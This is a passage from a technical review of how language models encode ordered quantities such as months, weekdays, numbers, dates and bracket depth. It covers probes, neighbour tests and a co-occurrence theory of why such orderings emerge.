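The vectors vary around these averages from sentence to sentence. In 16-token excerpts from web pages, Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors for the same weekday were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, while adjacent weekdays were 0.90 apart. Most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which moved all seven days together. When they removed this shared movement, the scatter fell to 0.23. Neighbour tests on contextual representations have to account for this scatter, but tests on input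 embeddings don't, because each token has the same input embedding in every context.

### Months on a straight line

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) is mainly about small models trained to compare items, but Singh also measured order in a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". Singh computed principal components for each set and correlated the items' positions along them with their ranks.

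For digits, the correlation was about 0.81 on the second component. The first component mainly separated 0 from the other nine digits, perhaps because 0 has different uses. Months had the weakest correlation, 0.41, which Singh attributes to the calendar being a cycle.

A perfect cycle does score badly on this measure. Suppose n items lie at equal intervals on a circle and are numbered from 1 to n. The correlation between their numbers and their positions along a straight line through the centre is

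$$r = \frac{1}{\sin(\pi/n)}\sqrt{\frac{6}{n^2-1}}\;\cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between that line and the best possible one. For twelve months, the factor before cos φ is 0.79. The best line starts between March and April and ends between September and October, so half the months still run backwards along it.

The correlation can be much lower than 0.79, because the principal components of an evenly spaced circle can point in any direction within its plane. If a component is at right angles to the best line, the correlation is zero, even though the months are in perfect order.

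But 0.41 gives no good reason to prefer a circle to disorder, because it is also an ordinary result for months in no order. With twelve randomly placed items, a single component gives a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about 19% of the time, and the best of three components does so about 46% of the time. Singh also recorded the best correlation among the first three components. If 0.41 is that maximum, it counts against a regular circle spanning two of the three. The squares of those two components' correlations would add up to 0.79², so the better of the two would reach at least 0.56.

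A neighbour test at k = 2 that counts December and January as adjacent could distinguish months in an evenly spaced circle, which would score 1, from months in a random order, which would score about 0.03.

The digit result is harder to explain by chance, because the best of three components would reach 0.81 for ten unordered items only about 1% of the time. A neighbour test would also be less sensitive to the unusual position of 0. Even if 0 is far from every other digit, its nearest neighbour can still be 1. The digit 0 can't pass the test because it is an end item, so its position could make at most one other digit, 1, fail.

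### Sizes

Singh found that the size adjectives were also ordered, with words like "tiny" at one end and "enormous" and "gigantic" at the other. Singh is inconsistent about how they compare with digits, describing digits as the most cleanly recovered in one passage but putting sizes first in the concluding comparison.

The exact order of size words, unlike that of numbers or months, is partly a matter of opinion. Most people would agree that "tiny" is smaller than "large", but it is unclear whether "enormous" belongs before or after "gigantic". Singh's result is therefore better evidence of a division between small and large than of fine order. A neighbour test would need words whose order few people would dispute, such as "small", "medium" and "large", and there are not many of these.

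All of Singh's vectors come from inside the network, but Singh gave the model each item separately, so a single-token item's vector in any layer depends only on that token's input embedding. (When a word was split into several tokens, such as "Sept" and "ember" for "September", Singh averaged their vectors.) The correlations were also roughly the same in early and late layers. This makes it plausible that the order is already present in the input embeddings, though a layer could still rearrange the vectors it receives.

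Singh also fitted a linear probe for each type of item and found that the probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.2 in every layer. The model therefore doesn't seem to have a single direction for "more" or "later" that digits, months and sizes share. The evidence is modest, since each probe had only about a dozen examples and the probe for digits did worse than guessing the average in some middle layers.

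### Decoding a left-out month

Štefánik and colleagues tested their wave probe on weekdays, months and the words "one" to "ten". They trained it on all but one item in a set, tested it on the missing item, and repeated this for each item. In each of the six models, the probe identified 6 of the 7 weekdays and 11 of the 12 months, but only roughly 5 to 8 of the 10 number words. The older probe of Kadlčík and colleagues identified 3 to 7 weekdays and 5 to 10 months.

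For weekdays and months, the probe's only mistakes were on Monday and January, the first items in each list. When the researchers reversed the lists, the mistakes moved to Sunday and December. They suspect the probe can't handle the value zero, which represents the first item. If so, the models may represent all the weekdays and months equally well.

Success on left-out items is good evidence of order, because the probe has to predict an item's position from the others. But it doesn't show that the order is circular. The probe adjusts the period of each wave, and a wave much longer than a year rises steadily from January to December, so the probe could also fit months arranged on a line. As with numbers, success also doesn't show that adjacent months are nearest neighbours.

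It is also unclear which vectors the result concerns. Štefánik and colleagues refer to "embedding representations" in their text but to the models' internals in the caption of their results table. If they used input embeddings, the result is the most direct evidence so far that the embedding table contains the order of the months.

### Brackets, indentation and tables

Some ordered quantities depend on where a token is in a text, such as how many brackets are open around it. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied three tasks involving such quantities, as well as the magnitude of numbers, in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They trained linear probes to predict each quantity. They also averaged the vectors for each value, such as all tokens with three open brackets around them, and counted the principal components needed to capture 90%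 of the variation between these averages.

| Quantity | Values | Best held-out score in the three models | Components for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Table row | 0–14 | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Number magnitude | 0–8 | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar claim that bracket depth is already ordered at the embedding layer, because a token's identity directly encodes it. This can't be true of the input embeddings. In "((x))", the first bracket opens depth 1 and the second opens depth 2. If each is a separate token, both get the same row of the embedding table, and only the model's layers can distinguish them.

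The average input embeddings could still differ between depths, because different depths contain different mixtures of tokens. For instance, ordinary words might be more common outside brackets, and certain kinds of bracket more common deep inside them. Such differences would come from the sample of text, and the embedding of "(" would still contain no information about depth.

The averages also show less order than a single component suggests. In layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, and only depth 0 clearly stands apart. When all but one of the averages coincide, a single component captures all the variation, even though the averages that coincide have no order among themselves. One direction found by a sparse autoencoder does become steadily more active as depth increases, which is some evidence of finer order in that layer. But the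 model could have counted brackets in earlier layers, so this order may not come from the input embeddings.

They also argue that attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, hardly rearrange the averages. To measure this, they correlated the distances between averages before each head's projection with the distances after it. Here too, one outlier can produce a high correlation. Eleven depths give 55 pairs, ten of which include depth 0. If those ten distances are much larger than the rest, the correlation will be high as long as depth 0 stays far from the other depths, even if the projection rearranges the others.

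The probe results also fit poorly with the claim. The bracket probe was at least 99% correct on its training data but only 53–57% correct on new data, though this is still well above the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven depths. Bassi and Tomar suspect that the probe learned links between particular brackets and depths that did not hold for new tokens. If so, token identity is an unreliable guide to depth, which contradicts their explanation of the early arrangement.

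The same objection applies to table columns, which they also describe as computable from a token's identity. The column separator is the same token whether it follows the first column or the seventh. Their probes identified columns best in the middle layers, as one would expect if the model had to count.

Many tokenizers have single tokens for runs of spaces, so one could test whether the input embedding for an indentation of eight spaces lies next to those for four and twelve. Bassi and Tomar instead labelled tokens with their indentation level and found that the arrangement of these levels formed gradually across the layers.

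Number magnitude, the power of ten just below a number, was the only quantity without a clear curve. The averages for tens, hundreds, thousands and so on did not line up in order, even though a linear probe could partly predict magnitude. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 split numbers into digits, so magnitude depends on how many digits there are. When a model reading 52,000 from left to right reaches the 5, it hasn't yet read the digits that determine the magnitude. The missing curve is therefore not evidence against the orderly number embeddings in models such as Llama 3, which have a vector for every integer below 1,000.

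### Ordered words in the embedding table

The clearest input-embedding results outside plain numbers are still those for ranks and large-number words in Wennberg and Henter's plots of ALBERT. Khatir and colleagues found separate groups for percentages, fractions, sums of money, and ratios and times, but their table of ordering scores covers only integers and years. They also plotted groups of personal and place names, which ran roughly from Japan at one end to Europe and the United States at the other. This is only a coarse order among groups, in a plot that reduces many dimensions to two.

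A neighbour test on months or weekdays would need only the embedding table. Gupta and colleagues note that each of the seven weekdays has its own token in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. The test should compare each weekday or month only with the others in its set, because the positions of "weekend" and "winter" in Mistral suggest that such words could otherwise appear among the nearest neighbours.

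Weekdays give much weaker evidence than months because there are fewer of them. If the weekdays form a perfect ring, randomly shuffling their labels would also give a perfect score one time in 360. For months, the figure is about one in 20 million. Testing weekdays in several models helps only partly, because models trained on similar text are not independent.

Words with several meanings are another difficulty. If "May" were far from the other months because it is also a verb, April and June could fail too, leaving a score of 0.75 for an otherwise perfect ring. The same problem would affect ranks, where "second" is also a unit of time, and letters or school grades, where "A" is also an article. To detect this, a tester can check whether the failures cluster around such words.

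## Reading numbers and dates with linear probes

The best-known evidence that language models represent numbers and dates in order comes from linear probes, which test whether the values rise along one direction. Such a direction can exist even when adjacent numbers differ greatly in every other direction, so a probe can succeed where a neighbour test fails. A neighbour test can also succeed where a probe fails.

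### What a probe fits and what R² measures

For a vector x, a linear probe predicts

$$\hat y = w\cdot x + b$$

where w holds one weight for each component of x, and b is a constant. Several of the studies below use ridge regression, which chooses w and b to minimize

$$\sum_i (y_i - w\cdot x_i - b)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part is the squared error on the training examples. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

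R² compares the probe's errors with those of always guessing the average value:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

A probe that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors when the values span a wide range. The integers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of about 289, so an R² of 0.99 still leaves a typical error of about 29. R² would have to reach 0.999997 to reduce the typical error to half a unit.

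### Held-out numbers and control tasks

A linear probe fitted to 800 numbers whose vectors have 4,096 components has about five times as many weights as examples. It can fit even random labels, so its accuracy is informative only on numbers left out of the training data. If 16 and 18 are in that data, the probe only has to interpolate to get 17, so leaving out a whole block, such as 300 to 399, is a harder test.

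A control task is a further check on what the probe could have learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed tasks with random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorizing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For numerical predictions, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the target values ten times and measured how much smaller the error was with the real ones:

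$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with real values}}{\text{error with shuffled values}}$$

Control tasks are most useful when the same items appear in both the training and test data, as words do in ordinary text, because a probe can then score well by memorizing each item's label. Each number has only one input embedding, and memorizing a random label for 16 doesn't help a probe label 17, so testing on numbers left out of training already provides most of the protection against memorization.

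A shuffled baseline has the same weakness here as in neighbour tests, because a probe can beat it by detecting only coarse order. For example, a probe that detected only the number of digits would do far better on real values than on shuffled ones.

### Early results on word vectors

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, fitted probes to 80% of the integers in a range, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives the root-mean-square error of their linear probes. The last column converts this error to R², based on the spread of the integers from 0 to 999.

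| Vectors | Error, 0–50 | Error, 0–999 | Approximate R², 0–999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.86 | 275.41 | near 0 |
| word2vec | 4.15 | 29.04 | 0.990 |
| GloVe | 3.21 | 23.27 | 0.994 |
| ELMo | 1.20 | 21.53 | 0.994 |
| BERT | 3.23 | 64.42 | 0.950 |

(ELMo and BERT are language models from 2018 that produce contextual representations.)

GloVe does very well here, but when Naik and colleagues tested GloVe vectors with nearest neighbours, fewer than one number in five was closest to the right number. The two studies used different sets of numbers, but their results are compatible, because a typical error of 23 is large enough for a number's nearest neighbour to be wrong.

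A probe can also score well when the model has learned nothing about quantity from text. Wallace and colleagues tested a small network that takes a number's characters as input and whose weights are random and untrained. With a nonlinear probe, its error for numbers from 0 to 999 was 9.67, compared with 13.77 for GloVe. A number's value can be calculated from its digits, since 537 is 5 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 7. A model with one token per number doesn't get the digits as input.

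### Dates and places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, popularized linear probes of time. They collected place names with their coordinates and three sets of dated items: 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates, and 28,389 newspaper headlines. They ran each name or headline through Llama 2 and Pythia models, took the vector at its last token in every layer, and fitted ridge regression. The table shows R² on held-out items for Llama 2 at 60% depth.

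| Predicted quantity | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, whole world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates, United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death, 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date, 1950–2020 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headline date, 2010–2020 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Nonlinear probes did little better. If the release dates were spread evenly over the 70 years, the best score in that row would mean a typical error of about seven years.

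R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the models compute most of this information as they process the name. The input embeddings could hardly contain it, because few names are a single token. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of these place and person names, usually into about three pieces. If a tokenizer cut "Cleopatra" into "Cle", "opat" and "ra", the input embedding at the last position would be the row for "ra", a token with no particular date.

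Gurnee and Tegmark probed the layers from layer 1 onward, but not the input embeddings. They also found that putting ten random tokens in front of a name lowered the score, which could not happen with input embeddings. Their results therefore do not show whether the input embedding for 1861 is next to the one for 1862.

They themselves raised the objection that a model might represent only which country a place is in, and that the probe could then learn a latitude for each country. The same objection applies to dates. If the dates were spread evenly over ten centuries, a probe that recovered only the century would score an R² of 0.99 without putting any two people from the same century in order.

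To test this objection, they left out whole countries or centuries from the training data. For each item, they then measured the share of items that the probe placed closer to that item's true value than it placed the item itself, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 2 70B, this error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 for years of death, but from 0.071 to 0.164 for places. They considered this only weak evidence against the objection, because a model could have other groupings that cross the boundaries of countries or decades.

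Barenholtz's results favour the objection. Without using a language model, he averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and predicted years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama 2's advantage lay mostly in assigning people to the right century, and within a century every kind of vector ordered them poorly. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people who share a name, matched Llama 2 7B on years of death. So even in the later layers, the evidence for order is strongest at the scale of centuries, which is far coarser than adjacent years.

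Some evidence suggests that the models use the information that probes find. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed one neuron in Llama 2 7B at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a work was written changed. Later, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) modeled the release dates in Llama 2 7B as a curve, built from several smooth functions of the date, rather than as a single line.

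### A number's value or its length

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) generated 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They trained probes to predict the logarithm of each number from the hidden states of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B at the number's last digit. R² was high in every layer.

Most of that score could come from length, because a probe given only the number of digits would reach an R² of about 0.99 on numbers chosen in this way. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, its predictions were close to the true values.

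Two other checks are more informative. Zhu and colleagues counted how often the probe's prediction was within 1% of the true number. A guess based only on the number's length would be that close about 1% of the time, and their probes were that close less than 50% of the time in every layer. The researchers also ran a control task in which the target was a random number with as many digits as the real one. The probes did better on the real numbers, so they must have picked up more than length.

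Both model families split numbers into digits, so this too is a finding about contextual representations.

An experiment on Mistral 7B shows that a model may not use everything a probe can read. The probes could read the part of a number processed so far, such as 567 at the third digit of 5678. For the sum 5678 + 1234, the researchers replaced the vector at that digit with the corresponding one from 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 6932, as if the first number had become 5698. The model took only the digit 9 from the new vector, although a probe could read 999 there. In another test, shifting the vectors in six middle layers along the probe's direction increased the answer in 73% of cases, so the direction does affect the output.

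### Digit by digit

The change of a single digit fits the findings of *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024). Levy and Geva trained a separate probe for each digit to map the vector to one of ten positions on a circle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers 3 and up. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases.

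A probe for the whole value, using one circle with 2,000 positions, was right less than 1% of the time. This doesn't mean that exact values are missing, because neighbouring positions on the circle are only 0.18° apart and a small error gives the wrong value. Kadlčík and colleagues decoded almost every exact value from input embeddings with a probe that combines many waves.

Levy and Geva also tried to change a digit by five, for example turning 375 into 325, by flipping the vector along the directions of the tens probe. Llama 3 8B then gave the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and in roughly half of cases the tens digit was off by at most about one. A similar change along a linear probe's direction worked less than 1% of the time. The digit code has some effect on the output, but the low rate of exact answers suggests that it is not the only code.

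Accuracy was low before layer 3, but this is weak evidence about input embeddings. Llama 3 splits numbers from 1,000 up into several tokens, and these made up about half of the numbers tested. For such a number, the vector at the last token starts as the embedding of that token alone, so the probes could not have read the whole number from it.

As a hypothetical example of a digit code, suppose each three-digit number's embedding consisted of three equal circles, one per digit, with the digits 0 to 9 evenly spaced around each. The six nearest neighbours of 537 would be 536, 538, 527, 547, 437 and 637, all at the same distance. The six nearest neighbours of 539 would include 530, because 9 and 0 are adjacent on the circle, but not 540, which differs in two digits.

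Near-perfect decoding by Kadlčík and colleagues shows that the embedding layers of several newer models contain information about numbers' values. Results from later layers have nonetheless encouraged the view that input embeddings have little order. According to the survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), size is partly readable from deeper layers but not clearly present in the embedding layer, and nothing guarantees that the vector for 10 has any particular relation to those for 9 and 11. The design indeed doesn't guarantee order, but training can still produce it, as the ALBERT results suggest. The survey also cites a plot in which successive integers do not rise steadily along the principal components, but numbers arranged in a horseshoe could produce the same result even if each were next to the right neighbours.

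### Logarithmic spacing

If numbers do lie along a line, the steps between them may shrink as the numbers grow. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Number Representations in LLMs*, using groups of numbers near successive powers of ten. They gave a model examples of copying, such as "5=5", followed by a new number and an equals sign, and took the vector at that last equals sign. They then projected the vectors onto one direction and fitted the gaps between successive groups to αβ^i. β would be 10 if the numbers were evenly spaced, because each gap in value is ten times the one before, and 1 if the spacing were logarithmic.

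| Model | Rank correlation (PCA) | β (PCA) | β (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PCA uses the first principal component, which is the main direction of variation. PLS (partial least squares) is supervised and looks for a direction related to the numbers' values. The spacing was close to logarithmic in all six models under PCA and usually more even under PLS, though the PLS value for Mistral is very uncertain. Fitting the values can therefore make the number line look more regular than it does along the main direction of variation.

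The high rank correlations reveal little about fine order. Five equally large groups in perfect order, with no order inside them, would give a correlation of 0.96. Length could again explain part of the result, too. AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of letters, which in Pythia gave a correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. Numbers did account for a larger share of the variation, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation.

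Other studies found that probes for the value itself do better than probes for its logarithm. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that the two findings are compatible, because one describes the overall geometry and the other describes how well a probe recovers values locally. AlQuabeh and colleagues similarly note that a logarithmic curve is almost straight over a short range.

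Logarithmic spacing can preserve local order, since a perfect logarithmic line passes the neighbour test at k = 2. But noise disrupts the order of large numbers more easily, because the step from 500 to 501 is only about a hundredth of the step from 5 to 6. This could be why ALBERT's numbers from 300 to 400 score lower than those up to 100. Larger numbers don't always score lower, though. ALBERT's years score highest of all, perhaps because they appear in text as dates.

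### Readable values without local order, and the reverse

Two calculations show that linear readability and local order are independent. They are simple geometry and do not come from any of these studies.

In the first example, the numbers from 0 to 999 are at equal intervals on a circle. Each number is next to its neighbours, as in the ring of months, but a linear probe projects the circle onto a line, which puts distant numbers at the same point. The best linear probe predicts roughly 500 for both 0 and 499. Its R² is 6/π², or about 0.61, and its typical error is 181.

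Now put the same numbers on a straight line in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a step of 0.1σ from each number to the next. Then add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every component. A probe that knows the direction of the line sees noise from that direction only. The positions along the line have a variance of 0.1² × 83,333σ², or about 833σ², so

$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{833\,\sigma^2} \approx 0.999$$

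A ridge probe that had to learn the direction from 800 of the numbers would do nearly as well on the other 200.

Distances include the noise from all 4,096 dimensions. For two numbers that are d apart, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(n+d)-e(n)\rVert^2 = 8192\,\sigma^2 + 0.01\,d^2\sigma^2$$

The step from n to n + 1 adds only 0.01σ² to the squared distance, while the noise makes the squared distances from n to different candidates vary by about 157σ². The line contributes that much only when two numbers are about 125 apart. The nearest neighbours of 500 would therefore be a nearly random selection of numbers within about 200 of it, and the topological ordering score would be close to zero.

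Even in this case, the probe's typical error is 10, and it gets the exact number only about 4% of the time. The line accounts for about 17% of the total variance, which is more than enough for a probe but far too little for a neighbour test.

Similarly, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) could reconstruct numbers from the embeddings of commercial text-embedding models with an R² of at least 0.95, although principal components explained less than 40% of the variance (*Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously (Student Abstract)*). The related workshop paper, *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (2026), names the providers as OpenAI, Google Gemini and Voyage AI. Text-embedding models turn a whole text into one vector. That vector is the output of the entire model, so the result doesn't apply directly to input embeddings.

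Davies and colleagues describe much of the remaining variation as noise. Some of it could be structure that a line does not capture, such as waves or a curve, which also take up extra dimensions. A neighbour test could help distinguish such structure from noise, because a smooth curve can keep adjacent numbers together while independent noise scatters them.

### Quantities and digit strings

Two numbers can be similar in value or in spelling. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances, one based on the difference between the numbers' logarithms and the other the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The Levenshtein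 distance is 1 between 100 and 200, but 3 between 199 and 200.

On average, logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, Levenshtein distance alone 21%, and both together 73%. The share for Levenshtein distance rose to 31% when the prompt marked the numbers as strings and fell to 16% when it marked them as integers. Both distances influenced the ratings in either context.

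Marjieh and colleagues trained two linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, using the layer 25 vector at the last token of the prompt, after the model had processed both numbers. One probe predicted the logarithmic distance between the numbers, and the other predicted their Levenshtein distance.

| Probe trained for | Correlation with logarithmic distance | Correlation with Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|
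| Logarithmic distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

The two distances have a correlation of 0.266. If the logarithmic probe's errors had nothing to do with spelling, its correlation with Levenshtein distance would be 0.917 × 0.266, about 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.393, which suggests that spelling also influences the probe. For the Levenshtein probe, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.17 with logarithmic distance, but the actual value is 0.527, so this probe picks up a lot of information about size.

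Each number appeared in about 19 training pairs on average, so the test used new pairs, not new numbers. The probes also read a comparison the model had already made, so they don't show how the two numbers' input embeddings are arranged.

The mixture can cause mistakes. Asked whether 685 or 791 parts per million is closer to 785, a model that relies on spelling may choose 685. On three-digit questions like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the number with the more similar spelling 37% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 0.02% of the time.

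If spelling alone determined the distances between input embeddings, local order would almost disappear. Among the numbers up to 999, 29 are one edit away from 537, including 37, 137 and 597, but only two of them are adjacent to it. A mixture of spelling and size could preserve most of the order. The nearest neighbours of 537 would then be 536 and 538, which are close to it in both respects. The order could still break where the tens digit changes. From 540, 539 is two edits away and 542 only one, so 542 would be nearer if an edit counted for more than one step in value. Numbers ending in 9 or 0 would then fail at k = 2, giving a score of about 0.8.

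The neighbour lists that Lee and colleagues published for GPT-2 medium are consistent with spelling influencing the embeddings. Of the ten neighbours listed for 450, seven are one edit away, such as 550 and 850, and for 56 it is eight out of ten. Periodic patterns could produce similar lists, since 450, 550 and 850 also share their last two digits. With periodic patterns, distance depends only on the gap between two numbers, so 539 should be about as far from 540 as from 538, whereas 540 should be further away if spelling matters. Averaging such distances over all the tens in an embedding table would show which explanation fits better.

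## How word co-occurrence produces order

Training does not directly reward a language model for placing 17 near 18. The best-developed explanation for the order that appears anyway is that items close together in a sequence tend to occur together in text, or near the same other words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a mathematical theory, which they proved for word2vec-type word vectors. They also compared its predictions with a language model.

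### From counts to vectors

For two words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them together within a short stretch of text, and let P_i and P_j be their overall frequencies. Karkada and colleagues estimated these from English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. They then combined them into a normalised co-occurrence matrix:

$$M^{\star}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

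An entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected from their frequencies alone. It is about 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as expected, and −2 if they never occur together. The formula adjusts for frequency, so a common number such as 100 does not get high entries just because it is common.

Word2vec training approximately finds vectors whose inner products match this matrix, as earlier work by Karkada and others showed. If the rows of W are the word vectors, training comes close to minimizing

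$$\lVert WW^{T} - M^{\star}\rVert^2$$

The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a pattern with one value per word that keeps its shape when multiplied by M*, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. Component μ of word i's vector is

$$W_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\;\phi_\mu(i)$$

where φ_μ is the eigenvector with the μth largest eigenvalue. Vectors with 300 components therefore contain the 300 strongest patterns in the co-occurrence matrix and leave out the rest.

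### Why months form a circle

The central assumption is that co-occurrence, after adjusting for how often each item appears, depends only on how far apart two items are. January and February should then have the same co-occurrence value as November and December, or December and January. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the value unchanged. The value for any pair of months is then C(d), where d is how many months apart they are.

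With this assumption, the eigenvectors can be worked out by hand. Take a wave that goes through one cycle a year, with the value cos(2πj/12) for month j, and multiply it by the matrix:

$$\sum_j C(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12} = \left[\sum_{d} C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi d}{12}\right]\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12}$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by the number in brackets, so the wave is an eigenvector. The corresponding sine wave has the same eigenvalue. Plotting these two components against each other puts the months on a circle in calendar order.

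Waves with two or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors, but they are weaker if C falls off smoothly. If C falls to about a third of its value over three months, the yearly wave accounts for roughly three times as much variance as the half-yearly one. Adding one half-yearly component to the circle bends it into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringles crisp. Earlier researchers had found this shape in language models.

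### Why years form a rippled curve

Years have no link from last to first, so the waves no longer have to fit a whole number of cycles into the range. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for an exponential C, which matches the Wikipedia counts well. Let x be a year's position, scaled to run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, and let C fall as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$. The components are then sine and cosine waves in x, with the cosines shifted to average zero. A component with frequency k has a typical size of

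$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

Slow waves are therefore the largest. The two slowest together form an open loop, similar to the horseshoe formed by ALBERT's number embeddings, and the faster, smaller waves add ripples to it.

This has an odd consequence for plots of principal components. The first component is proportional to sin(k₁x), and k₁ always lies between π/2 and π, so the wave turns back before it reaches either end. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers and C falls by a factor of e every ten steps. Then k₁ is about 3.08, and the first component rises only from about 245 to 755. The other half of the numbers run backwards along it, although every number is next to the right neighbours. (The example applies their formula to numbers and is not one of their results.)

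The same waves explain why linear probes can read dates. A probe can add up sine waves to approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the approximation. For many items on a ring, R² is 0.61 with one frequency, 0.89 with five and 0.94 with ten. Karkada and colleagues proved that the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of components. Their proof is for rings, but when they tested word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, the error on the training years also fell at the predicted rate.

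### What the theory implies for neighbours

Karkada and colleagues did not discuss nearest neighbours, but a short calculation gives the consequence. If the inner product of two vectors is C(d), their squared distance is

$$\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2 = C(0)+C(0)-2C(d) = 2\,[C(0)-C(d)]$$

So if C falls with every step, the distance between vectors grows with every step. The two vectors nearest to any inner item are then those of the items just before and after it, so local order holds at k = 2.

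The table uses $C(d) = e^{-d/10}$, which falls by about a tenth per step.

| Steps apart | C | Squared distance | Increase with one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 1.26 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.99 | 0.001 |

Items one and two steps away are easy to tell apart by distance, but items 50 and 51 steps away are almost equally far. The theory therefore predicts that embeddings keep nearby items in good order but that long distances are nearly uninformative.

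The calculation needs several conditions, one of which is that C falls as the gap grows. Translation symmetry does not guarantee this, because a C that goes up and down with a fixed period is also symmetric. Suppose the entries are e^(−d/10) plus b for even gaps d and minus b for odd ones. Then n + 2 is nearer to n than n + 1 is once b exceeds 0.043, and local order fails at k = 2. A wave with period 10 would need an amplitude of 2.8 to bring n + 10 closer than n + 1, which is impossible because no entry of M* can exceed 2. If C fell ten times more slowly, however, an amplitude of 0.45 would be enough.

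The vectors must also have equal lengths. The squared distance between two vectors is M_ii + M_jj − 2M_ij, so if lengths differ, a short vector can be close to many others and become a hub. In the Wikipedia counts for months, the exponential curve fits well except for each month's entry with itself. If that entry is off by the same amount for every month, all the squared distances change equally and the ranking of neighbours stays the same, but if the amount varies, the ranking can change.

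Finally, the inner products must match C, which requires enough components and a matrix without negative eigenvalues. About half of the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia matrix are negative. Word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. Karkada and colleagues showed that, under a simplified starting condition, the vectors for the words themselves reproduce a modified matrix in which the negative eigenvalues have become positive. Distances between embeddings therefore depend on whether the modified entries fall as words get further apart in the order. For months and years they do, again roughly exponentially.

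Local order does not require translation symmetry. If co-occurrence depended on the ratio of two numbers instead of their difference, the entry for 5 and 6 would be lower than the entry for 500 and 501, which breaks the symmetry. But each number above 2 would still have its highest entries with the two adjacent numbers, so local order would hold, as it does on a logarithmic line.

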